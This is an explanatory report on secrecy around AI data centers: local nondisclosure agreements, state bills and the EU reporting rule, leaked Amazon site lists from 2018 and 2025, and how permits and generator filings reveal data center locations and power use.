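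Eric Bonds, the sociologist who studied Virginia's nondisclosure agreements, told FXBG Advance, a Fredericksburg news site, that such agreements are common in economic development. He finds them far more worrying for a project that could use as much energy as a whole county than for a warehouse. In its campaign article *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, Public Citizen says seven in ten Americans oppose local AI data centers and argues that technology companies use the agreements because they know this. That motive is hard to prove, but residents lose the chance to object whatever the company's reasons are.

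### How a secret project proceeds

A developer usually approaches a local economic development office while still comparing sites. The project gets a code name, a subsidiary may buy the land, and officials sign nondisclosure agreements before they hear the details. The two sides then agree on terms for taxes, water and power, and the public learns of the project shortly before the vote or after it.

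The Applied Digital campus in Boyce, Louisiana, shows the sequence in unusual detail, because reporters obtained the agreements through records requests. The dates come from the NPR article on Michigan Public and from Natchitoches Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site visible from I-49* (2026):

- **December 2024:** Members of the state's economic development agency signed agreements with Applied Digital.
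- **Late 2025:** Residents began to hear rumors. In December the company bought a 672-acre parcel near the town.
- **January 2026:** Members of the local development board that was negotiating the deal signed agreements.
- **February:** The board created a special subdistrict covering the property.
- **March:** The local press named the company and reported construction at the site.
- **April 23:** The board approved the deal at a public meeting, with little discussion.
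- **May:** The state announced the project.
- **June:** Officials and the company faced residents at a town hall in a hot gym.

Sixteen months passed between the first agreements and the vote. At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every member of the board signed agreements. Shannon McManus, a resident and former sheriff's deputy, said people who asked about the rumors got no answer or were told the details were confidential.

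The location was no longer secret by the time of the vote. Four weeks earlier, local news had reported the company's name and roughly where it was building, which is what an attacker would want to know first. Residents still couldn't judge the project's effects, because the study they most wanted to read was being withheld. At the June meeting, officials and company representatives said that this outside study had found the environmental impact negligible, and the crowd booed when they acknowledged that they would not release it.

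Abigail Whittington, who lives in Shreveport, heard in November 2025 that a data center might be coming and asked the mayor and several state legislators about it. None of them answered, and all had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to an investigation by the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations. On February 23, 2026, the governor announced that Amazon was building a $12 billion data center on several campuses in northwest Louisiana.

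Residents elsewhere also say officials knew about projects before the public did. Residents of Pine Island, Minnesota, learned of a data center in September 2025, and the city approved it in January 2026. In remarks published by the Minnesota House of Representatives, one resident said the city and the developer had known about it for more than two years. Truthout's *Amid the Winter Storm, a Rural South Carolina County Quietly Approved* describes officials pushing through a $2.4 billion project as a rare storm approached, when most residents didn't know the project was under consideration.

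### Google's subsidiaries and its water use

Secret data center projects predate the AI boom. In May 2018, officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center planned by Sharka LLC, a company only a few months old. They declined to say who was behind it. Two months later, after the project was approved, the city revealed that it was Google, as Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post in 2019. Until then, residents had no way of knowing that they could oppose the tax breaks on the grounds that one of the world's richest companies didn't need them.

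Google has long had data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, and residents knew where they were but not how much water they used. The Oregonian/OregonLive asked the city for the figures in 2021, while Google was planning to expand. The city refused, calling them a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered their release, the city sued the newspaper to keep the figures secret. The city council approved a water agreement for the expansion that November, thirteen months before the city settled the lawsuit and released ten years of records. Google's water use had nearly tripled in five years, to more than a quarter of all the water used in the city.

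This is probably the clearest case of secrecy that hurt residents without protecting the site. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many gallons a building used last year. A competitor might learn something from the figure about the site's capacity or cooling, but Google has since published yearly water use for its data center sites, so the commercial harm can't have been very serious.

Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere. The Western Virginia Water Authority would not release how much water Google's planned data center in Botetourt County would use, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non disclosure agreements* (2026). In Racine County, Wisconsin, obtaining records of a Microsoft data center's expected water use took a lawsuit, Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* reports. In Hermantown, Minnesota, a records request revealed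 Google's plans for 1.8 million square feet of data center.

### How many governments sign

The most systematic count comes from Virginia, where Bonds and a student, Viktor Newby, sent freedom of information requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center project. They found that 25 of 31 had at least one agreement with a data center company, according to University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. NPR described the 31 as projects, but the researchers were counting local governments, so a county with ten projects and one agreement is counted once among the 25. The survey therefore does not show what share of projects were secret.

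Uphaus reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the agreements the university's researchers obtained around Fredericksburg often covered the development's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name.

Counts from other states are rougher. In Wisconsin, agreements covered four of the seven major projects under way in February 2026, and some officials knew of projects more than a year before the public did, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026). Reporters in Louisiana found that elected officials had signed at least 54 agreements since early 2024, but that figure covers every kind of project, including a steel mill and a golf tournament.

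### What officials and developers reply

Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, makes the fullest defense of the agreements. Companies won't share their plans if officials may repeat them, she told NPR, so without the agreements "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen." A company comparing Louisiana and Mississippi doesn't want either state to learn what the other has offered. She also argues that the agreements make the state more forthcoming, because they let it bring more officials into the talks, and earlier, without risking a leak that could lose the state the deal.

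The last point has some merit. No elected official signed an agreement with the agency in the final four years of the previous administration, but residents didn't necessarily know more in those years, and their representatives may have known less. Danny McCormick, a state legislator for the area where Amazon is building, wasn't asked to sign and didn't know the project was coming. Still, a senator who knows about a project but can't discuss it is of little help to a constituent who asks about it. Some legislators who signed agreements covering any project the agency might discuss with them also sat on committees handling bills that could benefit those projects.

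Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate concentration, disputes the claim about competition. If Louisiana can't find out what Mississippi offered, it may bid far more than it needs to. Garofalo traces the current practice to Amazon's 2018 contest for a second headquarters, in which every competing city and state had to sign a confidentiality agreement and the offers reached billions of dollars. On this view, governments that agree to secrecy weaken their own negotiating position, and taxpayers lose money even if they like the project.

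Bourgeois says residents who don't want a data center should have their community zone against one before any company arrives. Bruce Hamilton, who directs a free speech clinic at Tulane University, replied that communities can't be expected to legislate in advance against every new industry. That objection was stronger when few people had heard of hyperscale campuses. Saxena reports that at least 14 Ohio municipalities have now passed bans or restrictions. But a town that bans data centers in advance also turns away projects its residents might have accepted if they had seen the terms.

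In Boyce, Applied Digital and the local board each attribute part of the secrecy to the other. Ralph Hennessy, the board's executive director, said that the company required the agreements, that they are legal, and that the critics at the town hall were a "vocal minority". The board expects more than 1,000 construction jobs and 200 permanent ones. Wes Cummins, Applied Digital's chief executive, said the company generally lets local officials decide how to inform the public, and would love to do without the agreements because "it just feels sneaky to people".

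Kenny Havard, president of West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, declined to use nondisclosure agreements for a $10 billion data center that is now under construction. The parish posted the water and power agreements, land purchases, appraisals and signed contract on its website. Residents still worry about noise, water and tax incentives, but they can look up the incentives. Havard would accept confidentiality for a company's proprietary information, but not for land sales or tax breaks. This example and the recent pledges by Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI to stop asking local governments for nondisclosure agreements show that Bourgeois's claim is too strong, although one parish can't show that every developer would accept these terms.

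### Which details an attacker could use

Developers typically ask officials to keep confidential the tenant, the financing, the engineering design and, early on, the location. RAND's two tests, whether information would help an attacker and whether the attacker could get it elsewhere, give different results for each of these.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the engineering design, since drawings of power lines, cooling pipes and alarmed doors would help a saboteur and are hard to get elsewhere. Residents need to know how many generators there will be and how loud they will be, but they seldom need the drawings, because a developer can provide both figures without a floor plan.

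Keeping a project's financing secret has no obvious security value, since knowing the interest rate wouldn't help a saboteur. Some terms may be legitimate business secrets because lenders and rivals care about them, but tax breaks are different because they are public money.

Whether to disclose the tenant's name is a harder question, because someone with a grievance against a particular AI company could use it to choose a building, and a hostile state would like to know which campus trains which model. But a hyperscaler that builds its own campus normally announces it within a year or two, and until then the site is under construction and has no servers to protect. The security argument for secrecy is stronger when a tenant rents part of a building and never announces it. Even then, if officials are granting a tax break for the tenant's benefit, the public can reasonably ask them who it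 is.

Officials can't hold a meaningful hearing on a 300-acre project without saying where it is. Residents need to know whether the site is next to a school or above the aquifer that supplies their wells. The owner will have to protect the campus for decades after its location is widely known, so a few more months of secrecy before the vote add almost no protection. The public has less reason to ask about a small rented data hall in an existing building, which may need no new land, tax deal or rezoning.

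Total water and power use should be public in nearly every case. Residents and utilities can use the totals to plan, and publishing them does little to help an attacker, who can already see whether a site is large. Environmental studies can be published too, with any sensitive drawings removed.

### Laws and bills against the agreements

Lawmakers in more than a dozen US states introduced bills to stop governments from signing these agreements for large data centers. By late August 2026, only Delaware's bill had passed a legislature, and business groups were opposing the rest (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*).

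The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing nondisclosure agreements that would keep information about planned or existing data centers of 100 megawatts or more from the public. Any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable", according to the television station WBOC. The Senate passed the bill 20 to 0 and the House 37 to 3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026), and *Legislative Advocacy*, a list of Delaware bills updated in September, shows that the governor signed it. The threshold also makes sense for security, because it covers campuses too big to hide and leaves out small sites that obscurity might help protect.

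An earlier version of Florida's data center bill, Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), began with a ban on nondisclosure agreements. Lawmakers removed the ban after pressure from business lobbyists, the Miami Herald reported, although Governor Ron DeSantis had wanted strict transparency rules. The law as signed lets companies keep their plans confidential for a year, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Florida already let companies ask economic development agencies to withhold their plans for 12 months, with a possible 12-month extension, but the law abolishes the extension for data centers, the law firm Carlton Fields explains in *Florida Senate Bill 484*. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bryan Avila, plans to revisit nondisclosure agreements next session and sees "potential constitutional questions" in them because Florida guarantees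 access to public records.

Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro issued an executive order in August 2026 that prohibits nondisclosure agreements for data center projects and removes those projects from the state's fast-track permitting, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro signs executive order on data center development* (2026). The order binds only agencies under the governor, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Pennsylvania governor signs executive order imposing new requirements on data center development*, so a township can presumably still sign such an agreement. The order also requires the state's environmental agency to publish a map of proposed data centers, and requires operating data centers to report their energy and water use every year from July 2027. State representative Joe Ciresi said in Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi applauds Shapiro’s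 executive order on data centers, prohibition on NDAs* that the order adopts parts of one of his bills, and he blamed the Senate for failing to act on legislation the House had passed.

Other proposals have made less progress:

- **Minnesota:** A House committee approved limits on local governments' use of the agreements in March 2026 and sent the bill to the floor, according to League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements*.
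- **Wisconsin:** A bill from February 2026 would ban the agreements for data centers but preserve protection for trade secrets.
- **Utah:** A bill stalled in the Senate Rules Committee when the session ended, the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker shows.
- **Wyoming:** Lawmakers quickly rejected a bill with a much wider scope, according to Brechner News' *Bills would prohibit secrecy in data center agreements*.
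- **North Dakota:** In September 2026 legislators considered a ban covering all industrial projects. News From The States (2026) reported an amendment that would still allow agreements about information that state law already makes confidential. The governor considered the bill unnecessary.

The North Dakota amendment addresses the main security objection to a ban. If state law already protects security plans, officials don't need a private contract to withhold them. The legislature then sets the same secrecy rules for every project, and companies can't expand them by contract.

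Some local governments have set their own limits on nondisclosure agreements. Big Rapids Township in Michigan forbids its employees and elected officials to sign them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding. Pima County, Arizona, still allows them, but they expire 90 days before any vote, and the county must then disclose all the details, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. The Pima rule fits the reasons developers give for secrecy, because they can still compare sites and bargain over land in private, and it gives residents three months to study the result. Requiring full disclosure goes too far for engineering drawings, but the county could exempt them.

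### The European reporting rule

American bills mostly concern what officials may say before a data center is built, while the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report on data centers that are already running. The directive covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, one two-hundredth of Delaware's threshold, and exempts those that serve only defense or civil protection. Operators must report each data center's name, owner, municipality, floor area, installed power, and yearly energy and water use.

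The directive told member states to have operators publish this information, except where laws on trade secrets and confidentiality protect it. In 2024, a European Commission regulation set up a central database and made the exception very broad. The Commission and national governments must keep the information on individual data centers confidential and publish only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole. Someone who lives next to a data center in Frankfurt can therefore look up the total water use of Germany's data centers, but not the water use of that one.

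The security case for this confidentiality is limited. A single official list of thousands of sites would save an attacker a lot of searching and would include small buildings that no directory mentions. But the reports give the municipality, not the street address, and many operators are colocation companies that advertise their locations. Publishing totals for each municipality that has several data centers would tell residents most of what they want to know without identifying any one building. Neighbors can already see the largest campuses from the road, so withholding those sites' water and energy figures protects little besides the operators' commercial interests.

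### How to test the effects of disclosure

If disclosure drives investment away, states that ban the agreements should attract fewer projects than similar states that allow them. Delaware will be a poor test because in the same session it created a separate electricity rate class for large users, excluded them from a business tax credit and required them to produce renewable energy in the state, any of which could deter a developer. A cluster of new proposals just below 100 megawatts would be better evidence that developers are avoiding the ban, provided the other laws don't share that threshold.

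The companies' pledges may provide better evidence sooner. Microsoft gave up the agreements months before Amazon and OpenAI did. Researchers could compare how many sites each company secured in that period, how long approvals took and how large the tax breaks were. If Microsoft received smaller tax breaks but lost no projects, that would support Garofalo's claim that secrecy mostly helps companies bargain. Losing sites to rivals that still negotiated in secret would support Bourgeois.

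Harm to security is harder to measure, because physical attacks on data centers are rare. Ten years without a break-in at West Feliciana's campus would be weak evidence that putting its utility agreements online was safe, since most campuses with secret agreements will probably have no break-in either. Evidence about how attackers prepare would be more useful. If police found permit drawings or a parish's utility contract among a saboteur's papers, and the details in them weren't available elsewhere, officials would have a specific reason to withhold that kind of document.

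## How leaked lists exposed Amazon's sites in 2018 and 2025

Amazon can keep its data center addresses off its website, but it needs internal lists of them to run the buildings. Employees need to know where to ship servers, whom to call at each site and which local taxes apply. Secrecy can protect the buildings only if those lists stay inside the company for as long as the buildings operate. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, put one of the lists online in 2018. In 2025, reporters obtained internal records that covered about eight times as many facilities.

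### What mappers had found by 2016

People outside Amazon were finding its data centers years before the first leak. The writer Ingrid Burrington described a visit to one in Waging Nonviolence's *The cloud is not the territory* (2014). A friend had used internet addresses to work out roughly where some of Amazon's machines were, then noticed that Google Maps labeled a building in Sterling, Virginia, "Amazon-Vadata". Vadata is a subsidiary that Amazon uses for its data centers. The building had no sign naming the tenant, and the only logos Burrington noticed were on the generators and the badge of a guard, who asked Burrington to stop taking photos.

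Burrington planned a later trip by searching the web for Vadata's name, according to Defense One's *Why Amazon's Data Centers Are Hidden in US Spy Country* (2016). The name appeared in municipal paperwork, including records of utility fines and tax arrangements, and the search produced addresses in Ashburn, Sterling, Haymarket, Manassas and Chantilly. A news story gave the exact address of another site, an Ashburn data center that had caught fire during construction. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon is setting up shop in a classified U.S. intel facility* connected Vadata to a government site in Virginia through a tax break worth about $2.7 million.

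Using the name Vadata kept Amazon's name off the paperwork, but anyone who learned the Vadata name could search for many sites at once. A company avoids this problem by setting up a different subsidiary for each project, as Meta has done in Louisiana and Texas.

Burrington expected to find only "bits and pieces" of Amazon's network, and did. An outsider could find an Amazon data center with a few web searches, but could not count on finding a particular one, let alone all of them.

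### The Amazon Atlas

On October 11, 2018, after a week of tweeting satellite pictures of data centers, WikiLeaks published a 20-page internal Amazon document from late 2015, marked "Highly Confidential". WikiLeaks' *Amazon Atlas* (2018), the page that introduces it, describes more than 100 data centers in 15 cities and nine countries. iTnews' *AWS Sydney data centre locations leaked* puts the total at 116, just over half of them in the United States:

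| Area | Facilities on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Northern Virginia 38, San Francisco Bay Area 8, Seattle 8, northeastern Oregon 7 | 61 |
| Asia-Pacific | Japan 12, China 9, Australia 8, Singapore 6 | 35 |
| Europe | Dublin 7, Germany 4, Luxembourg 3 | 14 |
| South America | Brazil 6 | 6 |

The document also contained practical information for employees. Synek writes in *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see* that many entries gave contact names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some sites needed special approval to accept a delivery, and others had no staff. Computer Weekly's *WikiLeaks goes public with alleged list of AWS datacentre locations* mentions shipping instructions and reminders about San Francisco's tax laws. The document also linked to other internal documents that the public couldn't open.

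An intruder could find it more useful to know which buildings have no staff than to know an address. But Amazon could respond to the leak by changing its contacts and delivery rules, or posting a guard at an empty site.

At one data center, in Manassas, Amazon used the name "Vandalay Industries" on badges and in letters to the building manager. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secret Amazon Data Center Gives Nod to Seinfeld* traces the name to the television comedy, in which the unemployed George Costanza claims to be close to getting a job at a nonexistent latex company of that name. Synek describes Vandalay as one of Amazon's shell companies, but in the document, as WikiLeaks quotes it, the name is only a false one for use at one site. Axios' *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations* (2018) calls that site an apparent outlier. Amazon more often used Vadata's name or space in other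 companies' buildings.

Axios also noticed that the document listed eight earlier versions, all from August to October 2015. Employees were therefore revising it every week or two, presumably because many of them used it. WikiLeaks published the list three years after the last dated version but didn't say when it had left Amazon or who else had seen it, so it may have been secret for much less than three years.

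Amazon's rule is to tell only people who need the locations for their work, but that can still be a large group, and outsiders also have business reasons to know them. Before the leak, one customer said on an Amazon forum that the software company SAP wanted the street address where its program would run before issuing a license, according to DatacenterDynamics.

### WikiLeaks's reasons and Amazon's silence

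WikiLeaks's editor-in-chief said it was "important for the public to know where their data is stored", especially when the company holding it was competing for a large government contract. Amazon already had a $600 million cloud contract with the CIA, and bids for a Defense Department contract worth up to $10 billion were due the next day. WikiLeaks also turned the list into a puzzle game, the Quest of Random Clues, to encourage people to research the sites.

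The list did little for the stated purpose, because a customer who looked up all 38 sites in northern Virginia still couldn't tell which held their records. iTnews objected that WikiLeaks hadn't explained why the public needed the locations, when most governments already require their data to stay in the country. ITPro Today suggested that WikiLeaks might have wanted to influence the Defense Department's choice. It also recalled that AWS had stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010, saying that WikiLeaks had broken AWS's terms of service by publishing material it had no rights to.

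AWS declined to comment to Data Center Dynamics, and several other outlets got no answer, so reporters couldn't confirm that the document was genuine. Some of it did match other evidence. Amazon's relationship with Equinix, one of the landlords on the list, was well known, and a public permit list from Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality identifies Amazon sites by the same kind of code.

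The leak listed eight sites in Sydney. Six were in other companies' buildings, and iTnews had already heard rumors about one of those landlords, NEXTDC. The new information was that Amazon ran the other two sites itself. A building that a company owns can still be hard to find, at least if it is plain and few people are looking for it.

*Mapping out Amazon's invisible server empire*, a 2019 article in The Verge, points out that Google Maps already labeled some of the sites and presents the extent of Amazon's rented space as the more interesting discovery. It describes most of Amazon's network as overseas colocation, which is an overstatement, since only 55 of the 116 facilities were outside the United States. The leak listed 38 addresses in northern Virginia, where Burrington's search had found only a handful, so nobody had to repeat that search.

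Amazon's chatbot Q may have caused another leak in late 2023. Three days after Amazon announced Q, employees warned that it was revealing confidential data, including data center locations, according to Platformer's *Amazon's Q has 'severe hallucinations' and leaks confidential data in public preview*. Amazon denied that Q had leaked anything confidential. The employees also complained that Q made things up, so some of the locations may have been wrong.

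### The 2025 documents

On November 24, 2025, Bloomberg and the investigative website SourceMaterial reported on internal Amazon documents that both had seen. SourceMaterial reported that Amazon used 924 data centers in more than 50 countries in 2023. Bloomberg reported that by early 2024 the company was using more than 440 colocation data centers and more than 220 rented "edge" locations, which connect customers to Amazon's network near large cities.

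Unlike WikiLeaks, the two outlets published totals, cities and electricity figures but no street addresses. Neither needed the addresses, since SourceMaterial was mainly interested in Amazon's environmental impact and Bloomberg in whether the company had enough capacity for AI.

A careful reader could have estimated the total two years earlier. In late 2023 Adam Selipsky, then head of AWS, said Amazon had three times as many data centers as its nearest competitor. Microsoft, that competitor, was advertising 300 buildings, which implied about 900 for Amazon. Companies that track individual sites had found far fewer, with Baxtel listing 449 and DC Byte 364. Amazon's website mentions three "availability zones" in Mumbai, each with one or more data centers, while the leaked records show 16 data centers there.

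Amazon didn't dispute the figures in its reply to Bloomberg, but its spokesperson, Aisha Johnson, said "we own and operate the majority of our data centers". If the total of 924 includes the edge locations, Amazon rented about 70% of the sites, and the statement is wrong as a count of buildings. The statement is more plausible if the total excludes the edge locations, or if Johnson meant computing power, of which colocation supplied only about a fifth.

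### Why rented space is harder to find

Someone looking for an Amazon-owned campus can search deeds, permits and tax agreements for Amazon or its subsidiaries. When Amazon rents space in a colocation building, those records name the landlord, and Amazon's lease is a private contract. Researchers told Bloomberg that this makes it impossible to track the company's full network.

Only Amazon's presence in the building is secret. The space it occupies ranges from a few racks in one room to most or all of an enormous building in cities such as Frankfurt and Tokyo. Amazon's colocation sites used 7.8 million megawatt-hours in 2023. If there were 440 sites, each drew about 2 megawatts on average, roughly one five-hundredth of the New Carlisle campus's capacity.

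Landlords sometimes reveal part of the arrangement to their investors. In January 2013 Corporate Office Properties Trust (COPT) announced that it had bought 34 acres in Loudoun County, Virginia, and Waging Nonviolence named Amazon as the planned main tenant. When COPT later announced leases for two buildings in northern Virginia, it called the tenant only a "Fortune 500" company and withheld the precise locations, according to Data Center Dynamics' *COPT signs Fortune 500 company for two build-to-suit data centers in Virginia*.

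Renting also means more people know where Amazon's sites are. Amazon had at least 180 colocation partners, and employees at any of them could reveal that it was a tenant. But each partner knows only about its own buildings, so a complete list almost has to come from Amazon. In Frankfurt, an attacker might not need a list, because most of Amazon's 50 German sites are there and a guess at a large colocation building could easily be right.

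This kind of concealment can also keep regulators uninformed. In 2024 a former Amazon employee wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission that undisclosed leased sites could hide a monopoly in cloud computing. The commission did not open an antitrust investigation.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

The 2015 list was out of date when WikiLeaks published it. It lacked every region Amazon had opened since, and its count of nine Chinese facilities predated Amazon's move to sell its infrastructure there. Outsiders have used public permits to fill some of the gaps, and Greenpeace USA (2019) also used them to estimate Amazon's energy use in Virginia. Insider counted 102 Amazon data centers in northern Virginia that were running, under construction or planned, compared with 38 on the leaked list.

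Amazon's total number of sites rose from 116 in 2015 to 924 in 2023. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of site, since iTnews found that the 2015 count omitted Amazon's edge locations in Australia. But the total doubled about every three years even if 220 edge locations are subtracted from the 2023 count. At that rate, a list that was complete when compiled would cover only about half of Amazon's sites three years later.

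Entries on an old list can stay correct for years. Amazon can leave a rented room when the lease ends, but it has little reason to abandon a large building it owns after a few years. An attacker who would accept any Amazon data center as a target could therefore still use the 2015 list, but someone looking for a newer site would need another source.

### Whether the leaks caused harm

No attack has been publicly linked to either leak. A man who plotted to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia in 2021 had researched the company's sites and sketched maps, according to the Dallas Observer's *Wichita Falls Militia Supporter Pleads Guilty*. Neither that article nor the Justice Department's *Texas Man Charged With Intent to Attack Data Centers* mentions the WikiLeaks list. The list contained no sites in the Gulf, where strikes hit Amazon data centers in 2026.

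This is weak evidence that publication was harmless. Investigators don't always explain how an attacker found a building, and a person who studies the list and then gives up may leave no trace. Outsiders would also have trouble seeing some kinds of harm, such as a caller using a leaked contact name to trick an employee.

Attacks are also too rare for a few years without one to show whether the leak raised the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 116 sites had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attacked in any year. The chance of no attack at any site in eight years would be about 40%, or about 16% if the leak had doubled the risk. Eight years without an attack would therefore be some evidence against a doubling, but almost none against a 10% increase.

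The 2025 leak is an even poorer test because the reporters kept the addresses to themselves. Its safety record so far is mostly a result of that decision, so it is little help in judging the risk of publishing the full records.

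## What permits, power filings and reporters reveal

Finding a data center through public records doesn't require an insider, as leaks like Amazon's do. Anyone who builds a large data center has to tell governments and utilities where it will be and roughly how much land, water and power it will use, and much of that paperwork is available to anyone who asks. Putting a subsidiary's name on the deed slows a searcher down, but an application to run a hundred diesel generators shows what the building is for, even if it's filed under the subsidiary's name.

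### The records a large project creates

In the United States, a large project usually produces most of these records, though the details vary by state and county:

| Record | Who files it | What it usually shows | When it becomes public | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deed | The buyer, with the county | The parcel and the buyer's legal name | When the county records the sale | The company behind a subsidiary |
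| Tax agreement | The company and a local government | Planned investment, jobs and schedule | Shortly before the vote, or after it | The company's name, some terms |
| Site plan and building permits | The developer, with the city or county | Number, size and layout of buildings | On filing or before a hearing | Floor plans, security details |
| Water permit | The operator of the water or wastewater system | Volumes and what the water is for | At public notice | Figures claimed as trade secrets |
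| Air permit | The owner of the generators or turbines | Number, size and fuel of the engines | On application, at notice or on issue | The tenant |
| Request for grid power | The customer, with the utility | Megawatts and new substations | When a board votes or the utility announces it | The customer's name, the price |
| Business disclosures | Contractors, landlords and lenders | Contract sizes, dates, sometimes chips | When the firm reports or advertises | The customer's name |

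A gap in one record doesn't protect a site if another record fills it. In Memphis, the applicant for a permit to build a recycling plant that would supply a data center with treated wastewater was CTC Properties LLC, a name few residents would have recognized. But the public notice from Tennessee's environment department, TDEC (2025), listed the water's users as a power plant, a steel mill and "the xAI Colossus data center". (xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX.) RAND's study of public maps left open whether someone could combine harmless records into something sensitive, but people now routinely do this for data centers.

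Contractors and partners can also disclose what the operator keeps secret. Epoch AI learned about Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana partly from a builder's account of its work there. The developer Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, gave the site's power capacity and number of processors in its 2024 impact report.

Companies can redact less of an air permit than of a tax agreement. Under Section 114 of the federal Clean Air Act, they can't withhold emission data from the public as a trade secret, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts a general description of an emission source's location as emission data when it is needed to identify the source. An operator can apply in a subsidiary's name, but it can't easily omit the facility's location.

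Requests for grid power are harder to find. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, notes in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that no one publishes a downloadable queue of planned data centers. It tracks more than 10,000 planned power projects, but for data centers it had to turn to sources such as state environmental permits. It also had to identify the owners behind holding companies like Wildcat LLC, which belongs to Meta.

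### Why backup generators require an air permit

A data center's backup generators sit idle nearly all year, but operators have to run them regularly to make sure they will start. This testing takes about 12 hours a year, according to *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators* (2026) by OPB, an Oregon broadcaster. The generators' large diesel engines release nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and a campus may have hundreds of them close to homes.

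Compute Law Blog's *Air permits for AI data center backup generators* explains that the Clean Air Act treats backup generators as stationary sources of pollution, which must meet emission standards and obtain permits. The data center itself needs no such permit. Tennessee's environment department says its air pollution staff regulate equipment such as engines, turbines and boilers, not data centers directly.

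The kind of permit depends on the site's potential to emit, which is the most pollution it could release in a year under the limits it accepts. A regulator calculates this by multiplying the number of generators, the power of each, the hours each may run, and the pollution released per unit of electricity. Suppose a site has 80 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each, which release 7 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. Together they would release 1,400 kilograms an hour and pass 100 tons after about 65 hours.

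A site that can't, or isn't allowed to, emit more than 100 tons of any major pollutant counts as a "minor source", according to Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026). Minor permits are quicker to get and involve less review, so operators accept limits on their generators' hours to qualify. Grist's *These data center developers asked Trump for an exemption from pollution rules* reports that Utah let the data center company Novva run its diesel generators for only 42 hours a year. Federal rules treat emergencies separately but don't define them. The law firm Williams Mullen's *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)* says the EPA only gives examples, such as a loss of power from the utility.

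An operator can't withhold the number and size of its generators, because the regulator needs both to calculate emissions. An outsider can use the same figures to estimate how much power the data center will use.

### From generators to megawatts

The estimate assumes that the operator wants to keep the whole site running through a power failure. If so, the generators must together supply at least as much power as the site draws at its peak. The steps are:

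1. Multiply the number of generators by the power of each.
2. Subtract the spares, since operators usually install a few more than they need in case some fail to start.
3. Divide by the ratio of the site's total power to its IT power, to remove cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

Amazon's permit filings for a campus in North Carolina list 592 backup generators, according to S&P Global. If each supplies 2.5 megawatts, a common size, they total 1,480 megawatts. If one in six is a spare, the rest supply about 1,230 megawatts. Dividing by 1.2, to account for cooling and other overhead, leaves about 1,030 megawatts for IT equipment. A reader could tell from the generator count alone that Amazon was planning one of the largest campuses in the country.

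The estimate depends heavily on the assumed generator size and share of spares. With no spares it rises to about 1,230 megawatts, and with 2-megawatt generators and one spare in six it falls to about 820. An actual permit normally gives the size of each generator but may not show how many are spares.

A reader could also miscount the generators. The utility Duke Energy has agreed to lease another 57 diesel generators on Amazon's land and power the site from them for less than a year, until a substation and transmission line are ready. Because they are temporary, adding them to the other 592 would overstate the site's backup power. Duke's generators are on the permit for its neighboring power plant, so someone who read only one company's filings would see only part of the site. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) and nearly 40 other groups argue that regulators should count all the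 generators as one major source.

### When backup is smaller than the load

The method fails when the operator doesn't install backup power for the whole site, which Epoch AI warns is increasingly common at the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a company training a model can save its progress and resume after a power cut, while a bank has to keep processing payments.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene shows how far an estimate based on permitted generators can fall short. Its permits cover 62 diesel generators and 10 gas turbines, according to *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, by Floodlight, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates energy companies. Even at an unusually large 4 megawatts each, the diesel generators would supply only 248 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of 147 megawatts per building comes to 1,176 for the campus's eight buildings, so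 counting only the diesels would miss almost four fifths of the load. Adding a generous 40 megawatts for each turbine raises the total to 648 megawatts, little more than half the estimated load.

A permit also may not show what the turbines are for. Abilene's permits allow them to run continuously, but Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use them only for backup. If a company used such turbines as its main supply, adding them to the diesels would count the same load twice. Researchers therefore need to check an estimate based on generators against other evidence, such as the utility's figures or the cooling equipment in satellite pictures.

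### Memphis: 15 turbines on paper and 35 on the ground

On June 5, 2024, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI would build the "world's largest supercomputer" in the city. When a reporter asked where, Ted Townsend, the chamber's president, said he could not identify the location because of "global security concerns," according to NPR (2024). City council members told NPR that they had learned of the project the night before or that day.

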